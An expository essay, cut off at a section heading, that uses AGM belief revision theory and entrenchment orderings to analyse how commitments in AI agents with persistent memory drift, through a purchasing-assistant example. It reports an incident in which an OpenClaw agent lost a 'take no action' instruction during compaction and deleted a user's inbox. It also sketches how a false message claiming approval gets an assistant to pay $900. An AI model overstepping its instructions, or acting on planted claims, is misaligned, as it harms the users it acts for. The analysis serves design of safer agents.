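# Belief revision theory as a model of goal and value drift in agents with persistent memory

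## Agents that remember, and what it means for their goals to drift

Belief revision theory is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with old. It became a subject of its own in the mid-1980s, combining computer scientists' work on procedures for updating databases with philosophers' work on what makes a change of mind reasonable. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, it grew partly out of attempts to describe changes in norms, such as legal codes.

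AI agents with persistent memory now face a practical version of the same problem. Besides facts, such an agent stores goals and rules that its operators expect it to keep. New entries can contradict old ones, and an attacker may be able to add entries. Engineers want to know which entries to protect and how to protect them without making the agent impossible to correct.

### How an agent carries anything into the next session

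A language model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between one call and the next (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). On each call, it has only what training fixed in its weights and the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can process at once.

An agent consists of a model and a program that calls it. At the start of a session, the program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as one that searches an inbox or places an order. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. When the session ends, the program discards the prompt and keeps only what it or the model has written to a file or database. The next session begins by copying some of that stored information into a new prompt.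 Persistent memory is information that an agent stores outside its model weights and reads again in later sessions.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, set three conditions for an agent of this kind. It must keep its identity across sessions, own lasting state that it can alter, and use that state in later action. An agent that wakes once a day can qualify, while one that runs continuously but wipes its state between requests does not. They also point out that memory undermines the usual safety argument. A clean prompt and properly authorised tool calls are enough to show that an agent that forgets will behave well, but in an agent with memory, a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence just by ranking higher in the memory search.

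### Four places for a commitment

Here, a commitment is any goal, value, standing rule or intention that ought to guide an agent across many tasks. For example, an assistant that buys supplies for a small firm might have a rule that every purchase over $500 needs a manager's approval. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) sorts agent memory into the live prompt, an external store and the weights. The live prompt has two parts, with different authors and different lifespans, so there are four places where the rule could be stored.

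The first is the model's weights. Training may have given the model a general reluctance to spend other people's money without asking. Commitments in the weights can be quite detailed. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values that was not in its system message. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the model's developer, confirmed that the description was part of the model's training. A commitment in the weights is present in every session, and removing it takes more training.

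The system message is the text that the operator, the business deploying the agent, puts at the start of every prompt. It stays the same until the operator edits it. A careful firm would probably put the $500 rule in it.

Users and the agent both write to stored memory, and text from an email or a web page can end up there if the agent takes notes on what it reads. An entry has no effect until the program copies it into the prompt as ordinary text. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that the user's instruction files enter as a user message after the system message, and that the model treats them as "context, not enforced configuration". For anything that must never happen, the company recommends a check in ordinary code, which applies whatever the model decides. The purchasing firm could have its payment software refuse any order over $500 without a signature.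 That would be safer, but because the software would enforce the rule, the agent could lose its own version without anyone noticing.

The last place is the conversation. A rule the manager types there on Monday morning holds until the session ends or compaction occurs, whichever is sooner. Compaction replaces older parts of an agent's history with a short summary to save space in the context window. In Claude Code, compaction can remove an instruction that exists only in the conversation, but the program then rereads the project's main instruction file from disk.

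Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent by four components: its goals, a generator that works out what to do, a memory, and an interface to the environment. In the purchasing assistant, however, goals and memory overlap. If the $500 rule is in stored memory, it is a line in a file, perhaps next to the office address, and anything that can overwrite the address can also overwrite the rule.

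### Drift and legitimate change

Commitments sometimes ought to change, so a change alone is not a sign of trouble. Drift here means a change in the commitments an agent acts on, when no one entitled to make the change made it and no good reason supports it. Three cases show why the definition needs both conditions.

*A user updates a preference.* In March the office manager told the assistant to book deliveries for the morning. In June she tells it that afternoons now suit her better, and the assistant replaces its earlier note. She is entitled to make this change without giving the assistant a reason.

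*A goal lapses because its reason proves false.* The assistant has been looking for a new paper supplier because it read in an email that the current one was closing. The current supplier then confirms that the report was wrong. The assistant drops the search without being told to, because the report was its only reason for searching.

These two changes look alike in a log file, but logicians distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "revision" for learning something new about the world and "update" for learning that the world has changed. Suppose an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If someone tells it that there is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine, but if someone tells it that a book has since been put there, it should conclude nothing about the magazine. The purchasing assistant needs the same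 distinction. The June preference doesn't mean that the morning deliveries in March were a mistake. But when the assistant discards the false report, it should also discard any note based on it, such as one to run down the stock of paper before switching suppliers.

An agent can lose a rule without anyone noticing, as happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, a program that runs autonomous agents on the user's own computer, and asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to take no action until she told it to. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent deleted everything, and Yue had to run to the computer to intervene. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives her explanation: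 the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

Yue had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. If she had, the agent still had a stored instruction to act when it lost her instruction restraining it. Either way, nobody had withdrawn her instruction, and nothing in the inbox gave the agent a reason to drop it. The loss doesn't look like a freak event, since *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction drops instructions about how to work and what not to do around six times more than descriptions of what to build.

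Freezing everything an agent remembers would be a mistake, because some memories go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that turns "You're going to Singapore in July" into "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Without it, ChatGPT would keep suggesting restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. Ding and colleagues likewise count perfect recall of a preference as a failure if the user has withdrawn it.

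### Belief revision in plain words

Suppose now that the purchasing assistant has three sentences in its stored memory:

- p: every purchase over $500 needs approval
- b: an urgent repair is a purchase
- v: Acme is a pre-cleared vendor

From p and b together follows a fourth sentence, q: an urgent repair over $500 needs approval. Nobody wrote q down. The sentence v plays no part in deriving it, and v has no bearing on approval at all unless somebody adds a sentence connecting the two. (A hurried reader, or a language model, might take "pre-cleared" to mean "exempt", but logic does not license that step.)

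The list {p, b, v} is a belief base, the finite list of beliefs that an agent explicitly stores. The belief set, K = Cn({p, b, v}), contains those beliefs and all their logical consequences. So K contains q, but also infinitely many trivial consequences, such as "either Acme is a pre-cleared vendor or it is raining", and no real agent could write them all out. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s supplied much of the formal framework, took the belief set to contain what someone is committed to believing given their other beliefs, whether or not they have noticed. That reading suits a language model fairly well, because the model may have p and b in its context and still fail to infer q when the repair bill comes in.

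AGM allows three kinds of change, which Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, treat as the fundamental operations of the field.

Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Suppose the assistant learns that the boiler repair is urgent and will cost $800. This is consistent with its existing beliefs, so the assistant adds it to them, along with the conclusion that the repair needs approval.

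Contraction means giving up a belief. Suppose the assistant has to stop believing q. Since q is not in the file but follows from p and b together, the assistant must remove p or b. Removing as little as possible leaves either {p, v} or {b, v}, so v remains in both cases.

Revision adds a belief while keeping the whole belief set consistent. AGM defines it using the other two operations, contraction followed by expansion. Revising a belief set K by a new sentence s means first contracting K by ¬s ("not s"), then expanding the result by s. This gives K ∗ s = (K ÷ ¬s) + s, where ∗, ÷ and + stand for revision, contraction and expansion.

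All three operations respond to an input, which is a sentence to add or remove. Yue's instruction disappeared without any such input, so the theory can describe the result as a contraction but can't explain what caused it.

Two agents with the same belief set but different belief bases can respond differently to new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first, plus the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are the same on these matters. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

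The same can happen to the purchasing assistant. Suppose that after handling a repair it makes a note of q, that urgent repairs need approval. Its belief set doesn't change. But if the firm later abolishes p, an assistant without the note loses q automatically, while one with the note keeps asking for approval of urgent repairs. Whether that is right depends on what the firm intended, which the file doesn't record. Foster observes that real agents are messier still, because their beliefs may lie partly in explicit memory and partly in retrieved text, summaries and model weights, and only some of this consists of sentences that a logic could work on.

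### The conflict the theory has to settle

On a Saturday, the assistant receives a message that a pipe has burst, that Acme can fix it today for $900, that the job is urgent, and that it needs no approval. The last claim contradicts q. If the assistant accepts the message, it has to give up p or b.

If the assistant gives up p, the approval rule no longer covers any purchase, including laptops. If it gives up b, it keeps the rule but has to conclude that this repair is not a purchase, and its file doesn't settle whether the next repair is one. Most managers would prefer a third outcome, in which every purchase over $500 except an urgent repair still needs approval. That weaker rule follows from p, so it is already in the belief set, and an AGM contraction can keep it while giving up p. The base doesn't list the weaker rule separately, so removing p removes it too. The assistant might also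 refuse the message, which standard AGM revision does not permit.

Logic alone does not choose between these outcomes. AGM makes the choice using an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give each one up. Almeida and Casals note that the theory requires some such ranking but offers limited guidance on how to obtain it from users, data or experts. AI companies have partial answers. Anthropic lists three kinds of "principals" for its Claude models: the company itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level, tells the model to put the higher level first in a conflict, and sets some rules that neither users nor developers can override.

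Both schemes depend on knowing where an instruction came from, and a line in a memory file may not show it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 160 deal with whether a stored item can change and only 72 with who or what permits it to influence an action. Anthropic says that if two instructions in Claude Code contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". A purchasing assistant built that way might keep p on one Saturday and drop it on the next. This leaves open which of these sentences should be hardest to give up when something has to change, and who decides.

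## Entrenchment orderings and which belief gives way in a conflict

AGM lets the agent choose which beliefs to give up. It sets conditions on the result, and later work proved that an agent meets all of them exactly when it behaves as if it ranked its beliefs from easiest to hardest to give up.

### Conditions on a reasonable revision

*On the logic of theory change*, by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, studies belief change through postulates that constrain the outcome of a change without specifying the procedure. The table gives the eight postulates for revision, where K is the agent's belief set and A and B are any sentences.

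| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ A = Cn(K ∗ A) | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | A ∈ K ∗ A | The agent believes the input. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A | The agent believes nothing that its old beliefs and the input do not jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K ∗ A = K + A | If the input contradicts nothing, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
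| Consistency | If A is consistent, so is K ∗ A | A consistent input never leaves the agent contradicting itself. |
| Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, K ∗ A = K ∗ B | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (A ∧ B) ⊆ (K ∗ A) + B | Learning A and B together yields nothing that the agent would not get by revising by A and then adding B. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬B ∉ K ∗ A, then (K ∗ A) + B ⊆ K ∗ (A ∧ B) | If B fits with what the agent believes after learning A, the converse also holds. |

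The last two, the supplementary postulates, relate the agent's responses to different inputs. Suppose the purchasing assistant learns that a pipe has burst and that Acme can come today. If the second report is consistent with everything the assistant believes after revising by the first, it should end up with the same beliefs whether it revises by both at once or revises by the first and then adds the second.

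AGM defines revision by A as contraction by ¬A followed by expansion by A, a definition known as the Levi identity. Expansion involves no choices, so every decision about which beliefs to give up happens during contraction. AGM also has eight postulates for contraction. Most are unsurprising, such as the requirements that contracting by A add no new beliefs and that it remove A unless A is a tautology, a sentence that logic alone makes true. One postulate, Recovery, has been disputed for decades.

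### The ranking and the rule that uses it

*Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1988) sets out five conditions on an entrenchment ordering. A ≤ B means B is at least as entrenched as A, and A < B means B is strictly more entrenched.

- **Transitivity.** If A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C.
- **Dominance.** If A entails B, then A ≤ B. An agent that gives up B must give up A too, so losing A is the smaller change.
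- **Conjunctiveness.** Either A ≤ (A ∧ B) or B ≤ (A ∧ B). Nobody can give up "A and B" without giving up at least one of them.
- **Minimality.** If K is consistent, A lies outside K exactly when A ≤ B for every B. Sentences that the agent does not believe are at the bottom.
- **Maximality.** If B ≤ A for every B, then A is a tautology. Only logical truths are at the top.

The first three conditions make any two sentences comparable. By Dominance, A ∧ B is no more entrenched than either A or B. Conjunctiveness then gives either A ≤ (A ∧ B) ≤ B or B ≤ (A ∧ B) ≤ A. In simple cases one can therefore write the ordering as numbers, with 0 for anything the agent does not believe. A conjunction has the lower of its two parts' ranks, while a disjunction has at least the higher.

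The entrenchment ordering determines which beliefs remain when the belief set K is contracted by A. A belief B remains exactly if it was in K and either A is strictly less entrenched than A ∨ B, written A < (A ∨ B), or A is a tautology.

A picture due to the logician Adam Grove explains the disjunction. In it, every possible situation lies at some distance from the agent's present beliefs, with the situations the agent currently considers possible at the centre. This is a plausibility ordering, and the rank of a sentence is the distance to the nearest situation in which it is false. To stop believing A, the agent starts to consider possible the nearest situations in which A is false. It keeps believing B if B is true in all of them, which happens exactly when the nearest situation where A and B are both false is further away than the nearest one where A is false. Since A ∨ B is false only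 where both are false, this is the condition A < (A ∨ B).

### The Saturday message worked through

The purchasing assistant believes p (every purchase over $500 needs approval), b (an urgent repair is a purchase) and q (an urgent repair over $500 needs approval), which follows from p and b. The plumber's message amounts to ¬q. Under the Levi identity, the assistant must first contract by q and then add ¬q.

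Suppose the ranks are b = 1, q = 1, p = 3, q ∨ p = 3 and q ∨ b = 1. The assistant keeps p because q ∨ p ranks higher than q. It loses b because q ∨ b ranks no higher than q. Once it adds ¬q, it has to conclude that an urgent repair is not a purchase.

The approval rule survives because of its high rank, but it now covers fewer cases. An operator who checked the file would find p there, word for word, even though the assistant was paying for urgent repairs without asking.

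A different ordering keeps the weaker rule that exempts only urgent repairs, which is the outcome most managers would prefer. In this ordering, b has rank 3, the weaker rule has rank 2, and p, q and q ∨ p have rank 1. Contraction by q now removes p. It keeps b because q ∨ b has rank 3 or more, and it keeps the weaker rule because the disjunction of that rule with q has rank 2 or more. Dominance permits this ordering because p entails the weaker rule, so the weaker rule may be more entrenched than p.

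### What the representation theorem establishes

Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that every entrenchment ordering yields a contraction that satisfies all the AGM postulates, and that every contraction that satisfies them comes from some entrenchment ordering. Nebel (1992) summarises this result in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) states the equivalent theorem for revision and plausibility orderings.

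The proof relies on inferring the ordering from what the agent gives up when it has to stop believing "A and B". Unless the conjunction is a tautology, A ≤ B holds exactly when the agent gives up A, whether or not it also gives up B. Rott points out in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that economists infer preferences from choices in much the same way.

An engineer can therefore treat a well-behaved assistant as having an ordering even if nobody wrote one down. The theorem also gives a test for bad behaviour, because no single ordering fits an assistant that starts from the same beliefs on two Saturdays, receives the same message, and drops p the first time and b the second. AGM assumes that beliefs and input together determine a single result, which Gärdenfors concedes in *Belief Revision* (1992) is a strong assumption.

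The theorem doesn't determine which ordering is right. Both orderings for the Saturday message satisfy all five conditions, but one keeps p and the other drops it. An assistant that ranked the office address above the approval rule could satisfy every postulate. The theorem also assigns an ordering to each belief set separately, so it doesn't constrain how the ranks change after a revision, which matters when an agent revises its beliefs repeatedly.

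### Where the ordering gives no protection

An operator who gives a commitment a very high rank still fails to protect it in three ways.

*A direct denial removes the commitment whatever its rank.* Suppose the input is ¬p: "it is no longer true that every purchase over $500 needs approval." By Success, the assistant believes ¬p afterwards. Since ¬p is consistent, Consistency guarantees that it does not also believe p. Neither step depends on the ordering, which determines only which other beliefs are removed. In the first ordering above, p and q ∨ p both have rank 3, so q is removed too. A high rank for p therefore helps protect the rule from an indirect threat, such as ¬q, but not from a direct denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the basic revision postulates, and some later operators drop it so that an agent can refuse an input.

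*A rule cannot outrank its own instances*, although many operators would want the agent to hold general principles more firmly than particular cases. Let i be the sentence "if Monday's laptop order is a purchase over $500, it needs approval". Since p entails i, Dominance gives p ≤ i, and the same holds for every other instance. If there are finitely many possible orders and p amounts to the conjunction of its instances, Conjunctiveness makes p exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched instance, even if p covers a thousand orders. Gärdenfors's original idea was that laws of nature should outrank single facts, but a law can outrank only facts that it does not entail. The assistant can rank p above b because p does not entail b.

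Nebel's prioritised belief bases remove the restriction by ranking only the stored sentences, which whoever writes the base can put in any order. To remove a sentence, the agent works down from the top level, keeping as much of each level as it can, provided that what it keeps doesn't imply that sentence. If there are several ways to do this, it believes only what follows from every one of them. In Nebel's example, a suspect claims to have gone swimming at the beach. The investigator knows that the sun was shining and firmly believes that swimming at the beach in sunshine gives people a tan, but the suspect has no tan. With the general rule at the top, the weather next and the suspect's word at the bottom, the investigator keeps the first two and concludes that the suspect lied.

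The purchasing firm could likewise put p at the top of the base, b below it and i at the bottom. When ¬q arrives, the assistant keeps p, skips b because p and b together imply q, and keeps i. This order follows "principles above particulars" by ranking a rule above one of its own instances, which no entrenchment ordering allows.

Ranking the rule p at the top still does not protect it from counterexamples. Suppose the assistant learns that Monday's laptop order is a purchase over $500 and needs no approval, which is ¬i. It has to remove i, and since p alone implies i, it must remove p too. The firm then loses the entire rule over one laptop, because the base contains no weaker version to fall back on. Nebel proved that a base with a single sentence at each level gives revisions that satisfy all the AGM postulates. Some entrenchment ordering therefore produces the same behaviour, with i ranked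 at least as high as p. Ranking the base is a more practical way for the firm to state its policy, because it has to rank only a few stored sentences instead of everything that follows from them.

*The ordering has no effect when an input contradicts no existing belief.* Suppose the plumber instead writes, "Your manager approved this repair on Friday." Call this sentence A, and suppose the assistant has no belief to the contrary. Then ¬A is outside K and has rank 0. For any belief B in K, the disjunction ¬A ∨ B is also in K and has a rank above 0, so contraction keeps B. The contraction step therefore removes nothing, whatever ranks the beliefs in K have, and the assistant adds A. The approval rule stays at rank 3, and the assistant pays the $900 because it believes the repair has the required approval.

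### Whether AGM really minimises change

Writers on AGM often present it as a theory of minimal change. In their account, an agent should change its old beliefs as little as possible and, when it must give one up, choose the least entrenched. Rott collected statements of these two maxims from leading authors, including himself, and argued that the theory conforms to neither.

Rott argues against the first maxim by showing that the obvious way of measuring change cannot separate the candidates. Let K contain ¬A, and let K′ and K″ be two different results of accepting A, both consistent and closed under logical consequence. Some sentence C is then in one but not the other, say in K″ but not in K′.

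1. The sentence "if A then C" was in K, because it follows from ¬A. It is still in K″. It can't be in K′, where together with A it would yield C. So K′ has lost an old belief that K″ keeps.
2. The sentence "A and C" is in K″. It is not in K′, and it was not in K, which was consistent and contained ¬A. So K″ has gained a belief that K′ lacks.

Each result therefore departs from K in a way the other does not, so neither counts as the smaller change. This holds even if one of the results comes from an assistant that accepts ¬q and forgets everything else it knew. The postulates permit that reaction, which Rott calls amnesic. It occurs when every belief that is not a tautology has rank 1. Then q ∨ v ranks no higher than q, and the assistant loses v, the belief that Acme is a pre-cleared vendor, along with the office address.

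The second maxim fails because the ranks of individual beliefs do not determine which ones the assistant keeps. Suppose p has rank 3 and b has rank 1, as in the first ordering, but q and q ∨ p have rank 3 and q ∨ b has rank 4. These ranks also satisfy the five conditions. When the assistant receives ¬q, it keeps b and drops p, although p is more entrenched.

This can be sensible. Perhaps the assistant half expects the accountants to stop classing repairs as purchases, so b is weak, but it is sure that repairs would need approval even then. News that they need no approval is then no reason to doubt b, and the likelier explanation is that the firm has dropped its general rule. Rott therefore faults the maxim, not AGM's rule. For anyone designing a memory system, though, the example shows that ranking the lines of a file by importance does not determine what an AGM agent will do, because the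 disjunctions need ranks as well.

Rott argues that the representation theorem does not commit AGM revision to minimal change, even though it describes every revision as a move to the nearest situations in which the input is true. The postulates do not require an agent to preserve old beliefs when the input contradicts them, and a theorem equivalent to the postulates cannot add that requirement. The orderings in the proofs may be no more than technical devices, since one could reverse them and describe the same revisions as moves to the farthest situations. Rott's argument seems right, and it leaves the formal theory intact. He takes no position on whether agents ought to be conservative. But an operator who wants a conservative agent must build that into the ordering, because an agent can satisfy every postulate and still forget nearly everything.

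### Irrelevant losses and the Recovery dispute

Losing v because of ¬q looks like a clear mistake, since nothing in the assistant's file connects Acme's status with approval. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed two conditions meant to prevent needless losses.

Core-retainment allows an agent to lose B in giving up A only if B helps to imply A, meaning that some belief set K′ within K does not contain A but would yield it if B were added. This condition is much weaker than it looks when applied to belief sets. K contains q, so it also contains "if v then q", which together with v yields q. So v counts as helping to imply q, though only through a conditional that the assistant believes because it already believes q.

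According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Relevance does for belief bases much what Recovery does for belief sets. Under Relevance, an agent giving up A may lose a stored sentence B only if some set between what remains and the original base does not imply A but does once B is added. In the base {p, b, v}, any subset that does not imply q lacks p or b, and it still does not imply q when v is added. The assistant must therefore keep v when it gives up q.

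Recovery requires that K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A. If an agent gives up A and then adds it back, all its old beliefs return. This works well when someone stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds it, but badly in other cases. Suppose someone has read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book was a novel, and gives up the belief that she had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. By Recovery, the reader must again believe in both the son and the daughter, even though the report mentions neither. An agent that removed a bad document from its memory could get the document's details back in the same way.

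Over belief sets, Core-retainment implies Recovery, even though it seems weaker. Take any old belief C. The sentence "if A then C" is also in K. Suppose the agent lost this sentence in giving up A. By Core-retainment, some subset K′ of K would not imply A but would imply it once "if A then C" was added, so K′ would imply "if (if A then C) then A". In classical logic that sentence is equivalent to A, so K′ would imply A, which is a contradiction. The agent must therefore keep "if A then C", and adding A brings back C.

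Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, which avoids Recovery by replacing the test A < (A ∨ B) with the simpler A < B. But it ties unrelated beliefs together. Given any two beliefs that are not tautologies, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. This would hold even for a scholar's beliefs that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction without Recovery as an open problem for belief sets.

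The dispute over Recovery matters less for agents than its length suggests because, as Rott observes, Recovery has no effect when contraction is only a step in a revision. To revise by A, the agent first gives up ¬A, and Recovery makes it keep every sentence of the form "if ¬A then C" for its old beliefs C. It then adds A, which implies all those conditionals anyway. Recovery makes a difference only when an agent gives up a belief without adopting its negation. The Cleopatra problem does not arise on a belief base. If the base contains "a son" and "a daughter" as separate lines, the agent deletes both when it gives up "a child", and adding "a child" back restores neither.

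### Why no general method will produce the ordering

Nebel remarks that it is "not obvious" how to arrive at an entrenchment ordering. Doyle (1991) argues in *Rational Belief Revision* that a universal method is unlikely to exist. One belief may be preferable to another for many reasons, such as being more specific, more recent, longer established, more probable, or from a source with more authority. Each criterion ranks only some of the alternatives, and the rankings often conflict, but a universal method would have to combine them into one.

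Doyle sets out five requirements for such a method, adapted from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. The method should produce an ordering from any set of criteria. If at least one criterion ranks one outcome strictly above another and none ranks them the opposite way, the overall ranking should also place the first strictly above the second. The overall ranking of two outcomes should depend only on how the criteria rank those two. No single criterion should always determine the overall ranking. Finally, if any criterion can compare two outcomes, the overall ranking should compare them too. Doyle and Michael Wellman proved that no method meets all five requirements when there are more than two outcomes.

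Majority voting shows what goes wrong. For the Saturday message, the assistant might drop b, drop p, or narrow p to exclude urgent repairs. Suppose its criteria rank the three outcomes as follows, best first:

- authority: drop b, narrow p, drop p
- specificity: narrow p, drop p, drop b
- recency: drop p, drop b, narrow p

Two of the three criteria favour dropping b over narrowing p, two favour narrowing p over dropping p, and two favour dropping p over dropping b. These majority preferences form a cycle, so none of the three options is best.

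The theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible set of criteria. Doyle notes that a method might succeed if the criteria were limited to certain forms, but leaves open whether suitable restrictions exist. If none exist, Doyle expects that people will have to construct the ordering by hand, for example by ranking the criteria. The top criterion then determines the order wherever it gives a preference, the next one applies where it gives none, and so on.

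This breaks the requirement that no criterion should always win. That would be a serious fault in voting, but a firm may well want its manager's authority to override recency every time. The bigger problem is inflexibility, which also affects strict rankings of the beliefs themselves. Doyle imagines an agent with 1,001 stored sentences of nearly equal value that has to give up either the top one or all the others. A strict ranking makes it keep the top sentence and discard a thousand that were almost as good. The firm might want this if the top sentence is its approval rule, but not if that sentence came first only because somebody had to put them in some order.

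## Treating goals, intentions and values as things to be revised

The approval rule p, "every purchase over $500 needs approval", has the form of a belief, and AGM can rank and remove it like any other. But the firm wants the assistant to follow the rule, which takes more than believing it. A belief should match the world, whereas someone with a goal tries to make the world match the goal. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Logicians have nevertheless applied belief revision methods to commitments by writing goals as beliefs, revising intentions alongside beliefs, or revising preference rankings.

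### Goals written as beliefs

The simplest method is to store each goal as a sentence about what to do, as the purchasing assistant's file already does. AGM then applies unchanged, as it did to the plumber's message. A goal can also lapse when the reason for it is deleted. If the search for a new paper supplier rests only on "our paper supplier is closing" and "if our paper supplier is closing, we need a new one", deleting the first sentence removes the goal too.

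This method hides an ambiguity in p. The sentence may describe the firm's policy, in which case a new staff handbook could show that it is false. But a description alone may not motivate anyone to act. Bradley and List (2008) explain in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that, on the Humean account, beliefs represent the world and desires provide the motivation. If that account is right, the assistant also needs a commitment to follow the firm's policies. That commitment isn't in the file, so protecting p does not protect it.

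One way to avoid the second commitment is to say that wanting something just is believing that it would be good. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1988) argues against a precise version of this claim, on which a rational agent wants something exactly as much as it believes that it would be good. For example, let A be "the assistant orders the repair" and G be "ordering the repair would be good", and suppose that the four combinations of true and false are equally likely. G then has probability 1/2, both overall and given A. The assistant then learns only that at least one of A and G is true. Three combinations remain, so G now has probability 2/3, but its probability given A is still 1/2. On this claim, the assistant therefore wants A to degree 2/3, but would want it only to degree 1/2 on learning that A is true. Lewis's decision theory rules this out, because it defines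 the value of A as the value to expect if A is true.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies that desire should match expected goodness, a thesis consistent with decision theory. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's proof depends on an assumption that Lewis's own principles refute. The dispute is about degrees of belief, which AGM does not have, so it doesn't rule out storing rules as sentences. But it is a reason not to build a memory system that uses confidence in "this would be good" as the strength of a goal.

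Plans cause a more practical problem. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) retells a story by the computer scientist Drew McDermott in which a train is approaching Nell, who is tied to the tracks. Dudley believes that if the train is going to hit her, he must move her. He makes a plan to do so and adds the belief that it will succeed. His beliefs now imply that the train will not hit Nell, so the plan has lost its justification and Dudley deletes it. Nell is then in danger again, and the cycle repeats.

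### Intentions revised jointly with beliefs

Van Zee and colleagues break the cycle by keeping beliefs and intentions in two databases, following the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. A separate planner supplies the entries. An intention is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will perform action a at time t, and the agent can have only one intention for each time.

Strong beliefs concern what is possible or inevitable whatever the agent decides to do. Weak beliefs are what follows if the agent also assumes that it will carry out its intentions. If SB is the set of strong beliefs and I the set of intentions, the weak beliefs are

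WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I}).

Dudley's belief that Nell will be safe is now a weak belief. The planner uses only strong beliefs, so the plan no longer removes its own justification.

The two databases must also satisfy a coherence condition. An agent can intend an action without believing that the action's preconditions hold, but it must not believe that they fail. Beliefs and intentions are coherent if the strong beliefs leave open at least one course of events in which the preconditions of all the intended actions hold together. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (van Zee and Doder, 2016) shows why the preconditions must be checked jointly, using the example of an agent that can afford to attend a workshop or a conference, but not both. Under an earlier definition, which checked each precondition separately, the agent could coherently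 intend to attend both.

The input to a revision is a belief, an intention i, or both. The agent first revises its strong beliefs by the AGM postulates, ignoring its intentions, which prevents wishful thinking. It then replaces its old intentions I with a new set I′ that satisfies five postulates:

- **P1.** I′ is coherent with the revised beliefs.
- **P2.** If i is coherent with those beliefs on its own, I′ contains it.
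- **P3.** If i is coherent with them alongside all the old intentions, the agent keeps every old intention and adds i.
- **P4.** I′ contains nothing except old intentions and i.
- **P5.** The agent drops no more than it must: adding back any dropped intention would make I′ incoherent.

P2, the counterpart of Success, lets a new intention displace every old one. Van Zee and colleagues prove that the operators satisfying these postulates are exactly those that combine a plausibility ordering with a selection function, which picks the intentions to keep. As with entrenchment, the theorem doesn't determine which selection is right.

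The result can depend on whether the agent revises by a new belief and a new intention together or one at a time. Suppose an agent intends to go to the dentist and then have a meal. It learns that it cannot eat after the dentist, and it also adopts an intention to go to the cinema at the time of the meal. If it revises by both together, P2 adds the cinema, which displaces the meal, and P5 keeps the dentist, so the agent ends up with the dentist and the cinema. If it revises by the belief first, it has to drop either the dentist or the meal, and the postulates allow either. If it drops the dentist, the cinema then displaces the meal and P4 prevents the agent from bringing back the dentist, so it ends up with only the cinema.

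The opposite order would have avoided this, because the cinema would have displaced the meal before any choice arose. The operator that van Zee and colleagues construct would also have avoided it, since it gives priority to the old intention scheduled earliest. But that operator would also keep a trivial errand at nine over an important appointment at noon.

A standing rule fits the framework less well, since "never spend over $500 without approval" is not an action at a particular time. Van Zee and colleagues face the same problem with a household robot that intends to buy food and cleaning equipment but cannot afford both. If the robot could pay for both by robbing a bank in between, the two intentions are coherent. If robbery is the only way to pay for both, the robot weakly believes that it will rob the bank. They suggest adding a strong belief that it never will, which again stores a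 commitment as a belief. They acknowledge that a later revision could remove this belief. If an agent should never do something, they recommend leaving it out of the agent's available actions. Payment software that refuses unsigned orders does much the same for the purchasing firm.

### Preferences revised on someone's authority

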